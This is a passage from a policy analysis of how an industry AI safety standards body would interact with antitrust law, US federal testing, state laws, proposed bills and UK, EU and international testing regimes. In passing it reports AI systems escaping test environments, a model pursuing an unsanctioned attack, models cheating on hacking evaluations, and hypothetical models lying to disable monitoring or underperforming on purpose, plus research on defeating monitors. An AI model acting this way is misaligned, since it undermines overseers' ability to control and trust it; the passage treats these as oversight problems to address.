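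Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, offer the most detailed advice on how to avoid capture. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, they compare a body funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the issuers whose bonds they rated. FINRA addresses this problem by having more public governors than industry ones on its board. Its by-laws require this majority, whereas the Securities Exchange Act requires only that one or more directors represent investors and companies that issue securities. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that even a public majority can drift towards other priorities as its members' interests change.

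They would therefore separate three jobs. Only funders outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies could pay for shared testing infrastructure through an engineering body such as MLCommons. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the evaluations, for example by pairing RAND's national security expertise with a civil liberties group's knowledge of rights.

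This seems affordable, because writing standards is much cheaper than running tests. A few foundations could match the Forum's annual revenue of $3 million. Computing power and laboratory trials cost far more, so industry would still pay most of the total cost. A company might then try to influence a standard by threatening to withdraw from the testing system. Nguyen and colleagues would guard against this with multi-year agreements that tie funding to model access, including access to unreleased internal systems, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either.

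SAFA would also need to decide in advance how to handle dangerous findings. Unlike FINRA's examiners, its testers might discover national security secrets, such as a model's ability to help design a pathogen. The Council proposal has three levels of disclosure: unclassified ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of capabilities. A small group with security clearance could pass on intelligence about threats to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests. Early access to every frontier model would also make SAFA a prime target for spies, so it would need security at least as good as the developers'.

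Their remaining advice is about trust. They want evaluation to become a profession with stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that evaluators don't treat it as a route to a job at a developer. They would reserve board seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protect funding for tests of harms such as loss of privacy. They also advise certifying a developer's testing process and continuous monitoring rather than a single test result, because the model may change after the test. But a certified process can still produce bad tests, so customers and regulators would need to see the results as well as the certificate.

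李 relates a more basic criticism from someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern about a risk by creating another institution. SAFA could answer this early by publishing a finding that one of its founders had failed a standard.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. His worry is reasonable even if the authority's founders mean well, because a company tends to think good safety practice looks like its own.

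Cost is part of the problem because it would weigh most heavily on small companies. If a full assessment cost $5 million, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.01% of its revenue on one, while a start-up with $25 million would spend 20%. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would spare most small companies, but a start-up that built one unusually capable model would face the full cost. FINRA partly solves this problem by charging larger firms more, and SAFA could likewise fund assessments with fees based on revenue.

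The exemption also depends on choosing the right benchmarks. A small model trained mainly on biology might score badly on general tests and still be dangerous. SAFA would wrongly exempt such a model if it set the threshold by general ability, but setting a low threshold for every specialised skill would subject many harmless models to full assessment. One solution is to run cheap screening tests for each serious danger and require a full assessment only of the models that score highly on them.

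Open-weight developers publish their model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download the model and run it privately. The developer can't monitor those users or recall their copies if testers find a flaw. A standard that required account monitoring would therefore rule out open release, regardless of the model's capabilities.

SAFA could avoid this by setting a limit on the risk that remains after release and letting each developer choose how to stay below it. An open-weight developer could then comply by showing that its model lacks the dangerous ability even after someone removes the safeguards and trains it further. The rule would still affect open developers most once their models had the ability, because safeguards wouldn't help them comply. But this difference in treatment would reflect a real difference in risk, and anyone who thought the limit was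 set at the wrong level could dispute the evidence for it.

Foreign open-weight models also show the limits of voluntary rules. SAFA couldn't make a Chinese company submit a model before release. It could download the weights afterwards and test them without anyone's permission. Governments would then learn what the model can do, but the testing wouldn't stop it from spreading.

Smaller companies may care most about taking part before the rules are finished. Nolan (2026) reported in August, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that they already had a similar complaint about the US government, which was keeping its evaluation framework private. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a more open process, in which a US standards committee invited industry, government, academia and civil society to help write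 a framework for managing frontier AI risks. So many groups will probably take longer to agree than three companies would. SAFA could publish a provisional standard quickly, then open it to comments and votes from outsiders before making it a condition of certification.

### What competition law allows

Gomez's word "cartel" also raises a legal question, because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. US courts usually weigh a joint standard's benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But if competitors agree to fix prices or reduce output, courts normally condemn the agreement without this weighing.

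The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some further protection. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to their standards work, including the use of standards to assess products. If a body notifies the government of its work in time, anyone who successfully sues it can recover only actual damages, not triple damages. To qualify, a body must be open, balance different interests, follow fair procedures, allow appeals and work by consensus. A SAFA that three companies controlled would probably not qualify. The law protects the body but not the companies taking part, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would remain exposed to triple damages.

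Two Supreme Court cases show how companies can use a safety standards body against competing products. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers on an engineering committee, one of whom worked for a manufacturer, used the society's name to suggest that a competitor's boiler safety device was unsafe. The Court held the society liable. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The Court let the verdict against one of the companies stand, although the association's rules had allowed this.

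SAFA would face the same danger if employees of one developer decided whether a rival's model was safe. It could greatly reduce the risk by publishing its criteria, keeping developers' staff out of decisions on particular models, and hearing appeals. It would also need to keep each member's confidential information from the others. A company that submits a model 30 days before release reveals its launch date and the model's strengths, which competitors could use to plan their own releases. SAFA's testers should therefore not report to anyone who works for a developer.

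Agreeing on how to test a model is much safer legally than agreeing on what to do with the results. If each company decides for itself whether to release a model, the standard mainly gives it and its customers better information. If all members promise not to release a model that fails, they have agreed to limit what they sell. A court might accept such a promise if it addressed a narrow, well-supported danger, but the companies couldn't count on it. A promise to deny outsiders computing power or cloud services would be riskier still, because it could amount to a group boycott. Brokers could deny discounts to outsiders only because Congress had expressly allowed it.

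A joint slowdown would be the hardest to defend under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument. Hassabis's original proposal would have been easier to defend, because a federal agency would have overseen the body. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court allowed the exchange to fix commission rates, which would otherwise have been illegal, because Congress had given the SEC direct power over them. That protection came from a statute, however, and an executive order might not have been enough.

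Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A favourable letter would help SAFA start work on test methods, incident reports and auditor qualifications, though it wouldn't stop a competitor from suing. The developers would probably need Congress to pass a law before they could make a binding agreement to hold back models or slow development.

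## How industry standards fit with testing by the United States government

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on testing frontier models, so most federal testing still depended on agreements that developers could decline. The two agencies that matter most are CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence. CAISI publishes guidance on methods, which developers can read and comment on, and the NSA has a central role in a classified hacking test.

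### CAISI's agreements with developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the institute's first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. On 3 June 2025, the Commerce Department (2025) announced that it would turn the institute into CAISI. The name changed again in 2026, and the centre's official page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though many people still write CAISI. The new name is consistent with an executive order of 29 September that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

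The centre's mandate is to be the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. OrangeSlices AI's *NIST's CAISI signs agreements regarding frontier AI national security testing* reproduces the announcement of further agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements let CAISI test models before public release and continue testing them afterwards. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations and had renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan.

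These agreements don't let CAISI stop a release, and the public learns little from them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about testing and didn't cover every frontier developer.

CAISI publishes evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. These models are open-weight, so CAISI can test them without permission and has no developer's secrets to protect. Outsiders can therefore examine this work more easily than CAISI's confidential work on American models, where a bad result could still change a release.

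CAISI publishes guidance on how it thinks developers should test. This includes drafts on benchmarks and uplift studies, as well as key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, which the escapes of July 2026 made urgent. NIST also runs a consortium through which companies and researchers contribute to its work. In 2026, NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name and, as The National (2026) reported, gave it six task groups on measurement and evaluation. An industry body that wanted its test conditions in federal guidance could start with the consortium.

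### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process for testing models' hacking abilities.

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark. They consult NIST but don't have to follow its advice.
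2. They set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", with protections for confidential information and intellectual property.
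5. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. Like Hassabis's later proposal, the order sets no minimum period.

Designation doesn't ban a release or require any particular safeguard. The order also specifies that nothing in Section 3 authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release, but this limits only what officials can do under that section. Later the same month, the government used export controls to freeze Anthropic's strongest models, so a developer that declines to take part can't assume it will avoid government restrictions.

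The order covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would not become a covered frontier model for that reason, which leaves biological testing to CAISI's agreements and the developers themselves.

### The NSA director's two roles

The order is ambiguous about whether the NSA's director sets the threshold or decides if a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as giving the director both jobs, and objects that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes if the same official sets the standard and applies it. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* also expects the director to make the final decision on each model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an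 intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST.

According to Breaking Defense (2026), the NSA may assess any model, even if its developer declines to share it, and may or may not tell the developer the result. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained that a developer can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind the label. The NSA can buy access to a released model or download an open one, but it would normally need the developer's help to test an unreleased one. Assessment without the developer's consent therefore mostly applies after release, when the result is less useful for preventing harm.

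The Congressional Research Service identifies other weaknesses. Major developers might not take part, the definition might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the danger. The order provides no new money for the benchmark. Government systems holding details of many companies' models would also attract spies, which could make developers hesitate to share those details.

### Aligning with a secret standard

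An official told reporters that the White House had finished the framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The government did not publish it, which led to the complaint from smaller developers that Nolan reported that month.

A developer can't match its own hacking tests to the government's, and so predict the government's result, because it doesn't know the government's test conditions. The NSA might give a model one attempt or fifty, a budget of $100 or $10,000, and a network with or without defenders. Changing the setup alone can move a result by more than 30 points, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold might also be higher or lower than the government's, and no public document compares the two.

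Large developers could still learn roughly where a secret threshold is. Suppose a company has four models that scored 30, 45, 60 and 80 on its own test, and the government told it that only the last two were covered. If the government's test ranks the models in the same order, the threshold falls between 45 and 60 on the company's scale. A start-up with one model would learn only which side of the threshold that model was on, so secrecy would hide the standard more effectively from companies that have had fewer models tested.

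The government still has good reasons to keep much of its testing secret. The tasks might contain unpatched flaws or methods that the NSA learned by watching foreign hackers, in addition to the usual risks of publishing test questions. A developer that knew the exact pass mark could also tune a model to score just below it without making the model much less dangerous.

The government could disclose the test's conditions while keeping the tasks classified, as with developers' own reports. CAISI could also run a public benchmark on the same models and publish the range of scores in which designation becomes likely. This would give developers a rough target for their own testing.

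The Federation of American Scientists proposes an outside check that would not require publishing the benchmark. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the models. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work with classified material. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The federation compares this with FedRAMP, the programme through which the government authorises cloud services. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order contains none.

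This would probably catch some technical errors, but it would add another step to a short review. The centres also work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be independent of developers but not fully independent of the agency whose benchmark they were checking. A second centre with a civilian sponsor, such as one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, would reduce that problem.

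### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, the same day as the order on "super intelligence", six companies signed a two-page voluntary accord with President Trump. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Later White House statements list xAI's owner, SpaceX, instead of xAI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry, during training and use. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess whether the controls work, and a committee of independent board members should oversee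 the whole process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The table combines the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* with details from The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

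| Date | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, and draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity | Which "critical areas" the controls must monitor |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | When the controls must be fully working |
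| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What happens if the company has not complied |

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) noted that the audits had no completion date, and *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (凤凰网, 2026) noted that "critical areas" was undefined.

Each company must hire an auditor by the end of December but has until the end of January to write the standards that the auditor will presumably check it against. A company could therefore choose an auditor with little experience of hacking tests and then discover that its standards depend on them. It could also write its standards after learning what its auditor can check.

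The larger difficulty is that each company writes its own standard. Suppose one company's standard gives staff 30 minutes to examine an alarm about a model leaving its test environment, and another's gives them two days. If both companies meet their own deadlines, an auditor could report that both sets of controls work, although the second gives a rogue model almost a hundred times as long to act. The dated commitments don't require the auditor to judge whether a standard is strict enough, to meet conditions for independence such as AEF-1's, or to publish its findings.

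A common standard would be most useful here, and the accord has at least created a place to write one. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. But as of July, two of the accord's signatories, Nvidia and xAI, did not belong to the Forum, and two of the Forum's members, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign the accord. The Forum would have to bring non-members into its discussions or relay decisions to companies that had no part in making them.

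The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. It has 120 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary and one of the task force's leaders, will build a system through which companies report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. If companies had already agreed on an incident form, as the proposed industry authority would require, the government could adopt it instead of creating another.

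### What the states require

State laws set less ambitious requirements for internal controls than the accord does, but companies that ignore the laws face consequences. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that states have kept passing AI laws even as the federal government has tried to remove rules it considers burdensome.

California's SB 53 came first, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as filling a gap that Congress had left open. Since January 2026, the law has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they approach national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

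SB 53 does not make any particular industry standard compulsory, but it requires a developer to comply with its own framework. A developer could write in its framework that it considers the Frontier Model Forum's guidance when it designs tests, and then depart from most of that guidance. But if it writes that it gives every model at least 20 attempts at each task, it has to do so. A company can therefore turn voluntary advice into a legal duty by adopting it in precise words. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague, and may help to explain why Anthropic and OpenAI have separate documents for legal compliance.

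New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks but gives them only 72 hours to report a serious incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. A company that must report an incident in both states will need the main facts ready within three days.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which passed in May 2026 (Transformer, *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*). Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) called it the strongest framework in the country. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year. As under the accord, if auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework will pass more easily than one with a demanding framework.

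Small differences in wording can also decide what a company reports. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from 2026. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident doesn't require actual harm, but it leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. If a model escaped from a test and staff stopped it before it hurt anyone, the federal draft might cover the escape where the state laws would not. If the model instead lied to disable its monitoring, the state laws might cover it and the draft might not. An industry reporting standard could avoid the problem by having companies report the facts that might matter under any of these definitions.

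### Three federal bills

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the part of that draft on frontier models as a bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that FRONTIER stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives the bill's number as H.R. 9925. Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

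Two more proposals followed in the autumn: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ on who sets the standard and who runs the tests.

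| Bill | Who sets the standard | Who tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER, revised | No binding federal safety standard | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR | The regulator, which would have to approve a model before release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI | The government | Government evaluators working inside the companies |

FRONTIER would leave the most room for industry standards. Verification organisations need standards to verify against, and without a federal one they would probably use developers' frameworks, the Forum's guidance or rules from the proposed industry authority. The government could still block a model it considered dangerous, even if the model had passed every test its verifier ran, because officials might judge danger differently.

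Under MONITOR, the regulator would have to decide what evidence is enough for approval, which would give verifiers a clearer target. Hashim and colleagues think its licensing system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That description differs from the executive order, which promises no compulsory licensing, but it fits how the government treated Anthropic in June.

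SAFE AI would leave industry the smallest role. Government staff would test models before a company used them internally or released them, and the commerce secretary could block a release. CAISI could also limit how fast companies' models grow in capability and require a specified level of human oversight. An industry standard might still help evaluators write their tests, but a developer couldn't choose a more convenient standard.

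In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and others including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and FAR.AI asked that government set binding safety standards, that audits be compulsory and independent, and that states keep the right to go further. SAFE AI fits these requests best. FRONTIER lacks the binding standards that the groups treat as a minimum.

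The main argument for private verifiers is that the government may lack the capacity to test every frontier model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposal for a similar system, warned that requiring models to pass CAISI's tests would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It still thought that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new market of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers.

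A rough calculation supports this. If five developers each released six important models a year, and each assessment took one team four weeks, the work would take 120 team-weeks, or about two and a half teams working all year. Even ten teams would cost little compared with what the developers spend on training. Testing models before internal use would add much more work, because companies make many more versions than they release. The government would also have to pay enough to hire people those companies want.

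SAFE AI's main weakness is that it would take effect slowly. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Several generations of models could be released before then, given that GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra within months. SAFE AI is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any of the bills that have not become law by then.

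### Routes from an industry standard to a government test

Suppose an industry body publishes a standard for hacking tests that requires disabled safeguards, at least 20 attempts per task, and a full list of tools. The government could use it in several ways.

CAISI could adopt an industry standard for its own tests or recommend it to developers. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 already tells federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies, where practical, instead of writing their own. Federal policy expects such bodies to meet much the same conditions as the 2004 law that limits their antitrust damages, so a standard that three developers wrote among themselves would probably not qualify. The Frontier Model Forum's guides probably would not either, though CAISI could still borrow from them. A standard from the US standards committee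 that ANSI described is more likely to qualify, which gives companies a practical reason to accept the committee's slower process.

Congress or a state could instead cite the standard in a law, in a more binding way than SB 53 does. Lawmakers would have to choose between citing a fixed version and citing whichever version is current. A fixed version could go out of date, as the early chatbot-style tests did. Citing the current version would let a private body change companies' legal duties without a public vote. Having a regulator approve each new version, as the SEC does with most FINRA rules, would avoid both problems but make updates slower.

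Under delegation, the government approves private verifiers to apply the standard. FRONTIER and MONITOR both rely on this, so the regulator would need a way to catch lenient verifiers. CAISI could repeat one assessment in five, chosen at random. A verifier that passed five models too easily would have about a 67% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8⁵). Repeating one in ten would lower that to 41%. The rechecks would work only if both testers used the same conditions, so delegation needs a precise standard more than the other routes do.

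An industry standard can't reproduce a classified government test, but it could require a system card to state whether the government tested the model, which version it received, how long it had access and whether safeguards were on. Officials would have to agree to the disclosure. Readers still wouldn't learn the result, but they could distinguish two days of testing on an early version from a month of testing on the finished model.

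## Testing by the UK, the EU and the international network of institutes

American developers also give unreleased models to Britain's AI Security Institute, although it has no legal power to demand them. The European Union has that power and has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Both belong to an international network of testing institutes, which writes guidance on how to test but has no power over developers.

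### How Britain gets access without a law

Developers benefit from giving the AI Security Institute access to their models. The institute's director said that companies share models because they want to know about any dangers in their own software (Hersey, 2025, *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute also has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and works with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models.

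In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners got the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), so the institute's access may already have been unreliable. In October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had changed its mind, and the institute regained access after 17 days.

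In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the missing legal power among ten gaps in Britain's rules. It added that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

A legal power would help against a developer that refused by its own choice. It would have helped less in September, because a company that obeyed British law would have had to disregard a request from its own government. Most leading developers are based in the US or China, so Britain could mainly threaten their British sales.

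### The institute's plan for best practice

On 12 October the AI Security Institute published its statement on technical best practice, after the prime minister promised to work towards standards for secure and transparent development. The institute argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems. It wants to work with companies and technical bodies such as CAISI to develop new practices and controls for the most urgent problems, including risks that arise before a model is finished.

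Some of its research could contribute to this. In 2026 the institute tried to defeat the monitors that frontier companies use internally, built a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sealed-off test environment, and investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack during one of the institute's tests.

Advice on monitoring, for example, could become a standard in stages. The institute might first advise developers to attack their own monitors before a large training run. Once several companies had tried this, they could agree on a fixed set of attacks and a way to score them. A standards body could then require a monitor to catch a stated share of those attacks. Each step makes compliance easier to check but the practice harder to change when models find new ways around the monitor.

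The last step would probably go through the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, where the British Standards Institution represents the UK. National members draft the text, comment on it and vote. A draft normally passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process often takes about three years, longer than most tests in this field have stayed useful.

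The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) says that formal risk management standards have well-developed terms and practices, tested in fields such as aviation and medical devices. But the AI versions predate general-purpose models and change less often than developers' own frameworks. A standard could address this by keeping its terms and reporting rules the same for years and putting the attacks or test tasks in an annex that experts update more often.

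Software may spread common methods faster than documents do. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry standard. Testers who use Inspect can record their runs in the same format and rerun each other's code, though they could still choose different budgets or numbers of attempts.

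### What the international network agreed

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new focus on measurement probably made agreement easier, because governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to measure a model.

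American guidance has strongly influenced the network. NIST (2026) noted that the network's early consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft on automated benchmarks. The network's first best-practice document builds on that draft. A company that commented on the American draft may therefore have influenced the guidance that evaluators in Kenya or Japan now read.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a document for outside evaluators who run automated tests built by others. The network advises that before testing, evaluators should write down why they are doing it, exactly which ability they want to measure, and what the test leaves out. They should then read some of the questions themselves and check that the best models don't all score near the top.

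The network suggests reserving 20 to 30% of the questions for the final score, setting aside two to five questions for trying things out, and using the rest to refine the prompts and settings. This makes the final score less precise. If a test has 100 questions, only 20 to 30 remain for the final score, and a model that solves half of them has a margin of error of roughly 18 to 22 points, compared with about 10 if all 100 were used. The network notes that the absolute size of the sets matters more than the percentages, so an evaluator with a small test should probably tune on fewer questions.

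Evaluators should also record the settings they tried and discarded, and keep complete logs of the model and any AI grader. The network recommends running short trials before the full test and reading transcripts of failed or odd runs. These checks matter because a model can raise its score without having the skill being tested, for example by finding a solution file left in the test environment. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

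The members left several questions open:

- whether a cheaper version of a test, using less computing power, counts as good practice;
- which steps an evaluator with little money should do first;
- how to measure a model's awareness of being tested when the model doesn't mention it;
- how to test a whole AI system, such as a customer service agent, instead of the model inside it.

Individual institutes have started on some of these. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how France's national institute advises evaluators to work out which decision a test will inform and to begin with light tests. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for more work on whole systems because those are what people use.

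The document's narrow scope limits it more than any of its open questions do. It doesn't cover agent tests in any depth, and it leaves out red teaming, trials with volunteers, tests of what a model tends to do, and the interpretation of results. Developers rely on these for most decisions about dangerous capabilities. The Zero Energy result, for example, came from an agent test. The network planned to work on agents next.

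### A joint test in ten languages

Institutes find it hard to get comparable results even when they cooperate in joint exercises. In early 2025 the Singapore institute led a joint exercise on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The institutes gave the models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. An AI model graded the answers, and people also reviewed them.

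The strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader both varied with the language and the type of harm. The grader's uneven reliability makes the differences in safeguards harder to interpret. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in both English and Telugu, but the grader catches 90% of those answers in English and only 60% in Telugu. The measured rates would be 9% and 6%, and the model would look safer in Telugu. The institutes also concluded that translations needed to fit the local culture and that human reviewers needed clearer instructions. A gap between two institutes' results could therefore come from the model, the translator, the grader or the reviewers.

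A later exercise, led by the UK, Singapore and Japan, moved on to testing agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (NAAIMES, 2025), published under the network's initials, lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the areas tested. The exercise was meant to improve testing methods, so its results are not a ranking of models.

A model's score can depend on which company hosts it. One host may let the model read longer documents than another, or store its weights with less numerical precision to save money. The network advises evaluators to compare their first few results with published scores and to investigate any large difference.

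### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common approximation for training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is above the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not.

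Developers of these models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial tests. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't specify how many attempts or which tools an adequate evaluation needs.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter that names four risks signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

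Evaluations under the Code must measure what they are supposed to measure, and their results must hold outside the test conditions and be reproducible by others. Testers must match the elicitation a realistic attacker could achieve and try to prevent the model from underperforming on purpose. The developer sends a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, generally by the time of release.

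The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer can do without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an adequate assessment, or if the developer searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. These exceptions are reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but the developer is the first to judge whether either applies, and it chooses the evaluator when neither does.

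### How a European standard would change the burden of proof

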